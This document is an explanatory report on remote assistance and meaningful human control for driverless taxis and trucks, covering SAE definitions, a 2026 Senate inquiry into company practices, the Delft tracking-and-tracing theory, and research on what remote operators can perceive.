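# Meaningful Human Control and Remote Assistance for Civilian Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

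## How people at a distance take part in automated driving

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and driverless trucks haul freight on American freeways. The companies that run them still employ people in operations centres, some on another continent, who respond when a vehicle encounters something its software cannot interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure or a van double-parked across the only lane. These people are generally called remote operators, though companies prefer "agent", "specialist" or "tactician". How much of the driving they do is disputed, and some of the dispute is about terminology.

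### The vocabulary of automated driving

Most of the terms come from J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a standard published jointly by SAE International, the association of vehicle engineers, and the international standards organisation ISO. The standard starts from the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning the next manoeuvre and signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of it. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it acts only for a moment.

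Engineers design nearly every ADS for particular conditions, called its operational design domain, such as a mapped city centre in fair weather. The upper levels of the standard's six-level scale differ in what happens at the edge of that domain or after a breakdown. At Level 3, the ADS performs the whole driving task but relies on a person to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without help. ISO and SAE define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Level 5 is the same but without the limits of a domain. Makers of driverless taxis and trucks classify them as Level 4.

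Under these definitions, a minimal risk condition need not be a good place to stop. A vehicle can reach one by halting in its lane of travel as well as by pulling onto the shoulder. A level describes the role that the designers gave the system, regardless of how well the system performs it. ISO and SAE give the example of a driver who uses cruise control and ignores the road but is still the driver. By the same reasoning, an ADS that drives badly can still be Level 4.

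### Remote assistance, remote driving and two neighbours

A vehicle that can always stop may still need help to get moving again, and SAE's definition of remote assistance is based on that need. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes SAE's definition of remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a person at a distance to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue "when the ADS [automated driving system] encounters a situation it cannot manage". Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT" (dynamic driving task), or of the fallback when something fails. The remote driver may even sit inside the vehicle, as long as he or she is not in the driver's seat using the built-in controls.

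Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, used an example to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance in an interview with SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driverless vehicle finds a double-parked car in its lane and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, so it signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. If that person steers it round using a joystick and a camera picture, this is remote driving, and Wendling put the vehicle at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre on its own, this is remote assistance, and she put the vehicle at Level 4. The standard itself is less strict, since it allows a Level 4 vehicle to accommodate a remote driver provided that the ADS can reach a minimal risk condition without one. Still, a company that wants the higher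 level has an obvious reason to describe its operators as advisers.

Companies describe their remote staff as advisers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote specialists at Aurora, a maker of driverless trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. It is harder to tell where advice becomes control than this comparison suggests.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016), dated 30 April 2021, is still the current edition. In September 2026, the British Standards Institution still listed its ISO/SAE counterpart, also from 2021, as current but under review. Work on the planned successor to the ISO/SAE text began in August 2023. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a separate committee draft of principles for human remote support, covers people who monitor and assist but not remote drivers.

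Remote monitoring means observing data from a vehicle, such as its position, state and surroundings, without acting on them. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate form of remote operation, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. They also report another category from earlier research, remote intervention, in which a person overrides the ADS with a discrete command but does not drive the vehicle remotely. Examples include releasing a vehicle to start or continue its trip, ordering a safe stop, and switching off the ADS.

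The boundaries between these categories are unclear. J3016 lists sounding the horn as part of the driving task, so a person who sounds it from an office is, strictly speaking, performing part of that task. Under the other scheme, the same act is an intervention because it involves no sustained driving. For *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 people from developers, research bodies, regulators and insurers, most of them in Britain, and found that companies used the terms inconsistently. They proposed a working test that assistance should never be so urgent that safety depends on an instant response.

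The inconsistency persists five years later. In March 2026, the robotaxi developer Motional told a United States senator that it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", but also described agents who approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path.

### A normal session at Waymo

Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward J. Markey is the fullest of these company accounts. Waymo runs more than 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities. When the ADS meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent who is trained and certified for that type of request. Some requests are trivial, such as checking that the cabin is empty or clean, while others call for a suggested path around an obstacle. Agents do not watch a car, or a group of cars, for signs of trouble. For that reason Ryan McNamara, the head of operations who signed the letter, rejected a comparison with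 aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration.

The agent reviews the scene and sends back an answer. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission both ways. It reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip takes roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The agent spends most of the remaining time interpreting the scene. Markey had asked for the worst-case time as well as the average, but Waymo's letter does not give a worst case.

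Meanwhile the ADS keeps driving, and the ambiguity may disappear, for instance because the obstacle moves. Waymo claims that the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. This may be partly because the ADS sends requests for more context even when it could confidently proceed. This use of requests is broader than SAE's definition, which covers only situations that the ADS cannot manage, and the difference affects any count of sessions.

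If advice arrives, the ADS checks it against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo cites a recorded case where an agent suggested a route and the vehicle held back because its sensors detected a cyclist about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it merge again, and it did. After handling a request, an agent returns to the pool and takes the next one, from whichever vehicle sends it. A smaller team of senior staff in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

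### The Senate inquiry

Waymo wrote in response to an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey. On 3 February 2026, he sent seven companies 14 questions, eleven of which were parts of a single request for a description of their remote operations. Aurora and Waymo replied that month, and the other five replied in March. His staff followed up by correspondence, and his office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report's main finding is that every company refused to disclose how often operators intervene, though their letters show that they refused in different ways.

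| Company | Its term for remote operators | What it wrote about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Specialists | Frequency "varies"; no figure |
| May Mobility | Agents | The rate keeps changing, and figures could mislead because companies do not measure alike; confidential |
| Motional | Agents | No rate, but unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to about 6% |
| Nuro | Remote assistants | No figure; details could expose security weaknesses or proprietary information |
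| Tesla | Remote assistance operators | Left the question out; a general appeal to trade secrets |
| Waymo | Agents | No figure; requests per mile have fallen "materially"; trade secrets |
| Zoox | Tacticians | No figure; the ADS notifies them only when it needs input |

Motional's percentages describe the mix of requests. They don't show whether the total rose, fell or stayed the same, because the mix can change completely in any of those cases.

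Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its ADS. This argument has some merit, because a high count would make the vehicles look more dependent on people than they are if the ADS sends many requests that it turns out not to need. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would have addressed Waymo's objection, but none of the companies supplied it.

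The ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself, but without the total number of requests, we can't tell how much work is left for human agents. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If, for illustration, the ADS sent one request every 20 miles and resolved nine in ten itself, agents would answer 20,000 requests a week. At one request every 200 miles, they would answer 2,000. Waymo's published statements are consistent with both figures.

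The letters are also the companies' own accounts, and lawyers or policy staff signed six of the seven. In 2025, however, the independent certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, spent several days at one of its centres and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the work met the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The industry wrote that best practice itself through the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a programme under SAE's affiliate for consortia, and Aurora says that it "led the charge" on the definitions. AVSC (2026) has since added guidance on training and human factors, which is also voluntary.

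Markey's office wants federal safety benchmarks, and not all of its inferences hold. Vehicles pull over when they lose their connection, which the office treats as a sign of how much they rely on operators. This is partly right, but Level 4 also requires vehicles to stop without help. The office has a stronger case on Tesla, whose operators may drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, which makes the missing data on frequency more important. The office's best evidence comes from outside the letters. All seven companies gave assurances that the ADS would not act on dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. This case shows that a vehicle can act on a wrong answer, but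 not how often that happens.

As is usual in this job, the agent in that case had to assess, probably within seconds, a street that he or she had not been watching. What must a person be able to observe to do that well? What may the person decide, and when should the vehicle reject an instruction? The demand for meaningful human control over machines developed in the debate over autonomous weapons, which raises a third question: how does advising a stationary taxi differ from supervising a weapon?

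## What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause. In 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Others soon adopted the phrase but left out "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), listed the resulting interpretations as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. The same ambiguity arises in traffic, where a person might control a fleet, a trip or a single manoeuvre.

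Article 36 explained "meaningful" mostly by what it excludes. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to give the phrase some positive content, because they feared that it would otherwise become an "empty platitude". From the statements of its advocates and the way armed forces use existing weapons, they drew three components:

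- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Design, testing and training give them effective control.

They were describing current practice. In April 2015, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, told the states discussing autonomous weapons that it took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS, 2015).

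In one of their examples, a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. This matters for remote operation because, on their view, neither distance nor dependence on machines rules out such control.

Their components all concern the person who operates the weapon, but a robotaxi has no such person for most of its miles. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both philosophers at Delft University of Technology, started from a more general idea in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which requires that the process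 producing the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may fail the first requirement because the phobia keeps them from acting on good reasons to go outside and help a stranger. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fail the second requirement, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and turned these requirements into two conditions for designers, tracking and tracing.

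### Tracking and tracing

Under the tracking condition, people must be able to show and verify that a system responds to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation. That means getting the relevant facts right as well as acting on them in the way that the relevant people have reason to want. For the factual part, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would have happened if things had been different. A vehicle tracks the presence of a cyclist in its path if:

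- it would detect a cyclist if one were there, and
- it would not detect a cyclist if none were there.

The part about reasons has the same form. If the relevant people had different reasons, the system would behave differently to match.

A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking does not have to be perfect. Software that works with probabilities can meet the condition if people set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose.

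Tracing concerns the people. A system's behaviour should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who helps to design, programme, operate or deploy it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects.

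The idea of tracing responsibility comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people. A pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system also relies on the engineers, inspectors and mechanics behind it. If the pilot could not have done better, responsibility may pass to those people.

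The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The system is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. In a civilian equivalent, engineers might know that their software often misreads a police officer's hand signals but assume that remote staff will catch the mistakes, while the remote staff accept that job but believe that the software reads hand signals well.

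Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Later work from Delft often treats meeting both as sufficient, which is a stronger claim. Neither version implies that the system does good, since people can misuse a machine they control well.

### The argument from responsibility gaps

Why should anyone design to these conditions? The argument can be set out in four steps:

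1. When a machine causes serious harm, some person should be answerable for it.
2. A person is fairly answerable only if he or she had some control over what happened and some knowledge of what the machine could do.
3. Autonomous systems can leave nobody with both.
4. So people should design these systems, and the organisations around them, to meet the tracking condition, which secures the control, and the tracing condition, which secures the knowledge.

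"Answerable" in the first premise covers four things that *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes: culpability, which is deserving blame; the ability to explain a system's behaviour to other people; the duty of public officials to explain it to a public forum; and "active responsibility", the capacity to meet one's obligations before anything goes wrong. The premise is therefore about prevention as well as blame, because a hazard that nobody regards as theirs to deal with is likely to remain.

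The second premise is about fairness, and the law does not always follow it. Some forms of liability require only a causal connection to the harm, not knowledge or intent. Someone who cares only that victims are compensated could therefore ask for insurance instead. The argument works only for those who also want blame to fall on people who deserve it, or who think clear responsibility makes harm less likely.

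Philosophers disagree most about the third premise. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can behave in ways nobody could predict or control, and that there may then be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Others deny that such responsibility gaps exist, or that they are new. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber test vehicle struck in 2018. The candidates for responsibility included the vehicle's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed it onto the road, and Uber, and one of them may have been fully responsible. Kozlovski points out that the theory of meaningful human control is neutral on whether true gaps are possible. It can rest on the weaker claim that people often fail to settle in advance who has to prevent a given harm, and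 who is able to.

Even if all three premises are true, a society has remedies other than design. It could refuse to use the machine, as Article 36 wants for fully autonomous weapons, or restrict where the machine goes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this second option as design. In their view, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. An operational design domain can serve the same purpose by keeping an ADS away from situations where it would fail to track what matters.

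### How the Delft project applied the idea to driving

From 2017 to 2021, engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft worked to turn the two conditions into something vehicle designers could use. They used "system" to mean the vehicle with its users, the road, traffic law and the institutions behind them.

For tracking, they sorted reasons by how closely each one bears on the vehicle's behaviour. A proximal reason, such as "turn here now", explains a single movement. A more distal reason, such as a plan to get home in the next half hour, explains a whole series of turns. Traffic law and a society's values are even more distal and limit which plans and movements are acceptable. Different people typically hold these reasons. For example, a driver wants the turn, a passenger wants to get home, and a legislature wants drivers to stop for school buses.

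On this scale, people can have control over a vehicle that they never touch. A robotaxi that stops for a school bus because the law requires it is responding to the legislators' reasons. Involving a person closer to the action does not always help. In Waymo's school-bus case, tracking failed because a remote operator's mistake kept the vehicle from responding to the facts on which the law depends.

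For tracing, the Delft group built a scoring table called an evaluation cascade. Assessors give each person a score of up to 5 on four aspects: operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and awareness of moral responsibility for it. They take the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of those four numbers is the final score. In a worked example, a vehicle that either a person or the automation could drive scored 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for awareness of moral responsibility, so its final score was 2 out of 5.

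This calculation, at least as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, can give a perfect score despite a responsibility gap. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 1 for feeling responsible, while an operator scores 1 and 5. If the other aspects also score 5, the result is 5, because the calculation uses the highest score for each aspect, even when those scores belong to different people. The 2018 theory classes the same split, between programmers and commanders, as a responsibility gap. To match the theory, assessors would have to combine each person's scores for understanding and responsibility before comparing people.

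The project also found evidence that the split occurs in practice. In a focus group, 11 Dutch driving examiners told the researchers that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance features in their cars. The engineering work was more tentative. In one simulation, an automated vehicle learned to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The researchers could not express the whole theory in equations and left out, for instance, how a society's values affect the risks it accepts. Most of the work was desk research and simulation, and the group listed remotely supervised Level 4 vehicles as a topic for future research. Its findings on drivers therefore do not automatically apply to people in an operations centre.

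### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Simeon Calvert, an engineer on the Delft project, thinks researchers have interpreted the concept in too many ways. His *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) compares how the concept is used in defence, driving and health care, and proposes a framework for any autonomous system. He criticises an earlier weapons framework because it covers only the operator, although designers, regulators and governments also influence what a weapon does. For driving, he describes how people exercise control by updating a system over time. Manufacturers and regulators revise the vehicle or its rules, while drivers improve through training and experience. An operations centre could do something similar by reporting its operators' mistakes to the people who design the software and the training, though Calvert does not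 discuss that case.

Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (June 2026), goes further towards working software. Interviews with experts on automated vehicles showed that everyday manoeuvres involve several kinds of reason at once, from social norms to vehicle handling. Suryana translated such reasons into a form that software can process and added a supervisory layer that works alongside a vehicle's existing motion planner, so developers need not design a new controller. In an overtaking scenario, the software scores possible paths against the reasons of the people affected, accounts for the balance between those people, and selects a path.

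The dissertation also tested whether researchers can observe meaningful human control from outside. In driving-simulator experiments, behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking during particular interactions, but researchers could not infer tracing from behaviour alone. For example, two operators can send identical commands even if only one of them understands the system or accepts responsibility for it. Suryana's studies involved people using or simulating partially automated cars, so they don't show how well the method would work for remote assistance.

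### How it differs from neighbouring ideas

*Direct operational control* is the ability to steer, brake or otherwise command a machine oneself. In the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic, control has roughly this meaning. Meaningful human control does not require direct operational control, and the case of the delayed remote driver below shows that direct operational control does not guarantee it.

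A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs their decision before it acts, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Both terms describe a person's role in the process, but not how much the person can influence the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone in the loop may lack the information or options to influence the outcome, or may influence only the parts that matter least. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people may also be limited by lack of time, by biases that come from how a system presents its information, and by their tendency to accept a machine's proposals passively. Waymo's agents don't fit either term well, because its vehicles often carry on without waiting for an answer and nobody watches them between requests.

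*Human oversight* has a legal meaning in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not apply directly to approved road vehicles, which the Act leaves to vehicle legislation, but it is a useful comparison. Like tracing, it requires that somebody understand the system, but it does not require the overseer to recognise a personal moral responsibility for what the system does. It also focuses on the period of use, whereas tracking and tracing also cover designers and lawmakers who did their work years earlier.

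### Three test cases

On the Delft account, a robotaxi that behaves well with nobody watching could be under meaningful human control for the whole trip if it tracks the reasons of its designers and of the legislature, and a safety engineer at the company knows its limits and accepts responsibility for them. Good behaviour alone doesn't prove this, because the vehicle might be relying on a feature of its home city, as the classifier relied on snow. The company would need evidence about how the vehicle behaves when circumstances change. If everyone who understood the software had left and nobody had taken over their responsibility, the vehicle would fail the tracing condition even if it drove just as well.

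Suppose a remote operator approves every request without reading it. The company could truthfully report that a human authorised each manoeuvre, but the approvals would track nothing, because the operator would have given the same answer if a child had been standing in the road. This is close to Article 36's example of a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instruction. The harm depends on what the vehicle does with an approval. If the vehicle thoroughly checks the proposed path itself, the operator is superfluous, and the system might still track other people's reasons. If approval permits a manoeuvre that the vehicle would not otherwise make, such as crossing into the oncoming lane, an unread approval is worse than no answer, because without an answer the vehicle would have stayed where it was.

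Responsibility in this case depends on why the operator stopped reading. An operator who had time to look and chose not to resembles the drunk driver. If the company set a pace too fast for anyone to read the requests, responsibility traces back to the people who set that pace.

The third case is a remote driver whose commands take effect one second after the events they respond to, not counting the driver's own reaction time. This driver has the most direct operational control of the three. At 10 miles an hour, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the car covers about 4.5 metres during the delay, and at 30 miles an hour it covers more than 13. If a pedestrian steps out within that distance, the car cannot respond to the driver's reasons in time. The delay matters less when the car is moving slowly round a fallen branch on a closed road, particularly if it brakes for obstacles by itself. A delay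 prevents tracking only when the relevant facts can change faster than commands arrive, so a rover on Mars can follow instructions that are many minutes old. Tracing also requires someone who understands how the delay affects the car and accepts responsibility for allowing remote driving under those conditions, which a driver who does not know about the delay cannot do.

### Objections and replies

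The reasons a vehicle should respond to can conflict. When a robotaxi is stuck behind a double-parked van, its passenger and the drivers behind want it to move, oncoming drivers want their lane kept clear, and the law may forbid crossing the line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated vehicle should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but probably not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Delft researchers have also suggested, as an illustration, that a vehicle should act on the most proximal reason, meaning the one closest to its behaviour, that does not conflict with a more distal one. Applied strictly, that rule could keep the robotaxi waiting until the van moves. Because a reason's closeness to behaviour does not determine its importance, somebody still has to decide which reasons take priority, and the Delft group accepts that this is a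 political and moral decision.

It may also be unclear what kind of reason the system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the theory in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, and Kozlovski cites his work for the distinction between reasons that count in favour of an action and reasons that merely motivate someone. A passenger's impatience is a motive for crossing the line, but a much weaker candidate for a reason the vehicle should respond to.

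Kozlovski's own, more fundamental objection is that even when a system has identified and weighed all the relevant reasons, they may not single out one best action. He argues that this creates difficulties for both tracking and tracing. Software like Suryana's will still select a path, because a scoring function can always produce a ranking, but when the reasons don't settle the choice, the ranking depends on weights that somebody chose. In most traffic this is tolerable, because if waiting and going round are equally reasonable, either will do. It is more troubling when the options put different people at risk, such as the passenger or a cyclist. The best available reply is to publish the weights and name the people who chose them. This doesn't remove the indeterminacy, but it makes somebody answerable for how it was settled.

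*Does tracking permit too much?* Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who makes an unlawful attack by deliberately using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that tracking holds, because the weapon does what the commander has reason to want. They defend this seemingly fatal result by distinguishing control from goodness. The commander is plainly culpable, so there is no responsibility gap. The reply works, but it means that certifying a robotaxi as under "meaningful human control" would give passengers no evidence that it was safe. If a company deliberately programmed its robotaxis to roll through stop signs, its executives might still be in full control of them.

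A related worry is that, with so many designers, regulators and legislators, almost any behaviour will match somebody's reasons. Such a match is too easy to find after an accident, so the theory can avoid this problem only if the people applying it decide beforehand whose reasons are relevant and then check whether the system follows them.

Tracking and tracing can each be measured only partly. Because tracking concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, developers can test some of it by replaying a recorded scene with one change, such as removing the cyclist or reversing the remote operator's advice, and checking whether the vehicle's behaviour changes as it should. Suryana's results suggest that records of real interactions can also help. Tracing depends on what people knew and which responsibilities they accepted, so assessors have to use interviews, training records and written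 assignments of duty. The resulting scores depend on judgement, and the evaluation cascade shows how a plausible formula can miss what it should detect. Suryana also put forward a proposition for debate with the dissertation, that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If that is right, regulators would do better to ask for evidence about particular reasons and people than for a single verdict.

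Tracing would be too demanding for front-line operators if they had to satisfy it themselves. An agent who takes a request from an unfamiliar vehicle and answers within seconds cannot know how the software was trained or where it tends to fail. Another of Suryana's propositions is that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Agents who see a vehicle only when it sends a request cannot perceive its situation continuously.

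The theory does not make that demand. Tracing requires at least one suitable person somewhere in the chain, and responsibility moves upstream when an operator fails through no fault of their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do give operators a more limited duty to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do. They give designers a matching duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. Kozlovski distinguishes being able to explain a decision from deserving blame for it. By that distinction, a remote agent can fairly be required to explain why they approved a path without being blamed for a picture that left out the cyclist.

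This reply protects operators only if the person upstream exists. Tracing requires only "at least one" such person, so a company could try to meet the requirement by naming an executive who has never seen the operators' screens. That executive would not qualify, because tracing also requires the person to understand what the system can do, including what its operators can see. If no one upstream qualifies, the operator may end up with the blame, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

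## What a remote operator must be able to observe

Asking operators to explain a decision is fair only if they could see what it depended on. A driver in the car gets most of this information without effort. They have been watching the road for several minutes, feel the car slow down, hear a siren before the ambulance appears and can turn to check the pavement. A person in an operations centre gets only what the cameras, microphones and network deliver, usually only after the vehicle sends a request.

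### What distance removes

Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. In the model they cite most often, Mica Endsley divides it into three levels:

- *Perception* is noticing what is present and where, such as a pedestrian, a road sign or ice.
- *Comprehension* is working out what these things mean together, including how far away they are and whether they affect safety.
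- *Projection* is foreseeing what will happen next, for instance whether a cyclist's path will cross the car's.

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich et al., 2021) applies this model to driverless vehicles. A remote operator perceives less than a driver because they do not feel the car brake or tilt. Street sound, if the vehicle transmits any, is poorer in quality and competes with office noise. A screen also fills less of the visual field than a windscreen and side windows do, so a movement that a driver would notice in peripheral vision may be on another monitor or not appear on any screen.

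Remote operators find scenes harder to understand partly because camera images show depth poorly. When a driver moves, nearby objects shift against the background more than distant ones do, which helps the driver judge distance. A forward camera gives less of this cue, known as motion parallax, and poor image quality weakens it further. An operator may therefore misjudge the gap to a cyclist they can see clearly. Other scenes are ambiguous at any distance, such as a crowd blocking the road, an example given by Mutzenich and colleagues. A driver may edge slowly through the crowd, but knows not to if the people are standing round a casualty. An operator who can't hear the crowd, or see what it surrounds, may not be able to tell these situations apart.

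Projection depends on knowing what happened earlier. A driver who saw a child run behind a van half a minute ago expects the child to come out again, while an operator who connects afterwards sees only the van. Endsley describes awareness as something people accumulate over time, but Mutzenich and colleagues argue that an operator who "drops in" on an unfamiliar scene can't do this.

An operator can also know things that a driver would not, because the vehicle has cameras facing several ways and sensors that work in the dark, and other vehicles in the fleet may already have reported a road closure round the corner. Reproducing what a driver perceives is therefore not obviously the right aim, although British policy came close to requiring it. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues reported in 2021 that the government's code of practice allowed trials with a remote safety operator only if the operator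 had the same level of oversight as a safety driver on board, but they could not tell from the code how a company was supposed to demonstrate this.

For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich's team showed ten participants eight driving videos from motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. They answered in their own words, so the researchers could learn what people notice without prompting. However, the participants had no decision to make, and they had seen the scene develop, whereas an operator answering a request may not have. A replay of the seconds before the request would give operators some of the same history. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey mentioned providing one.

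### Continuous monitoring

An operator who watches a vehicle throughout its trip sees the minutes before a problem, but attention fades when nothing happens for a long time. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite earlier research on this loss of attention and add that the operator must then concentrate fully as soon as a rare hazard appears. Their own experiment tested whether a different display could help people monitoring vehicles.

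Eighteen postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University watched three large monitors showing four camera views from a simulated vehicle. The vehicle drove or flew by itself for about ten seconds before an alert sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on it at 15 metres a second. Participants pressed a key when they felt confident, then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

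In some trials, participants also wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. For each approaching vehicle, they felt a one-second buzz at a point on the body that corresponded to its direction. In other trials, the researchers turned off the screens and left only the vest. Everyone completed three trials with each display for a car and three for a drone, 18 in all. After each trial, they rated their awareness and workload. The awareness score used this formula:

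awareness = understanding + attention available − attention demanded

| Display | Mean awareness, car | Mean awareness, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.28 | 15.98 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 |
| Cameras and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 |

Across both vehicles, participants reported significantly greater awareness with the vest, whether the screens were on or off, than with cameras alone. Their ratings for understanding rose significantly only when they had both the vest and the screens. Awareness was lower and workload higher with the drone, but the two tasks are not directly comparable. Other drones could approach from 14 positions at three heights, while cars could approach from only eight positions on one level, and the vest used a more complicated code for the drone.

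Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness in supervisory monitoring, but this goes beyond their data. Participants reported the positions and order of the hazards, but the analysis covers how aware they felt, as measured by a questionnaire, and not how often their reports were correct. Wang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which scores on this questionnaire were more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge.

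The displays also differed in the information they gave. The vest used the simulator's data to indicate where each hazard was, while participants with only cameras had to search four pictures for it. An arrow on the screen, based on the same data, might have helped just as much. The finding that the vest did not increase workload is weak too, because the experiment had only about a 39% chance of detecting a difference of the size it measured.

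A further problem for remote assistance is that a vest can signal only what the ADS has detected. It might warn an operator about a car approaching from behind, but it would not help with a police officer's gesture that the software can't interpret. The experiment also can't show whether vibration would keep someone alert through a quiet shift, because the sessions lasted no more than two hours, with frequent breaks, and the hazards came every time.

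### Arriving on request

Connecting operators only on request spares them long periods of watching vehicles. At Tesla, for example, operators monitor a queue of requests, and software assigns operators to vehicles; they can't connect whenever they like. However, when operators are connected only on request, they have to build up awareness of the situation from nothing while the vehicle waits.

Mutzenich and colleagues collected estimates of how long people take to understand a traffic situation. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' relative speeds. Other researchers found that drivers took about 8 seconds to notice developing hazards and about 12 to feel safe taking control in a simulator. Drivers already at the wheel of a partly automated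 car could take over faster, in about 3 seconds on average in one road study, but they had at least some sense of where they were.

Waymo's agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. By these estimates, many probably reply before they have a full picture of the traffic. This can be safe if the question is narrow, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane, and the ADS keeps track of everything else, but it would be dangerous if the operator had to judge whether there was time to pull out in front of an approaching lorry.

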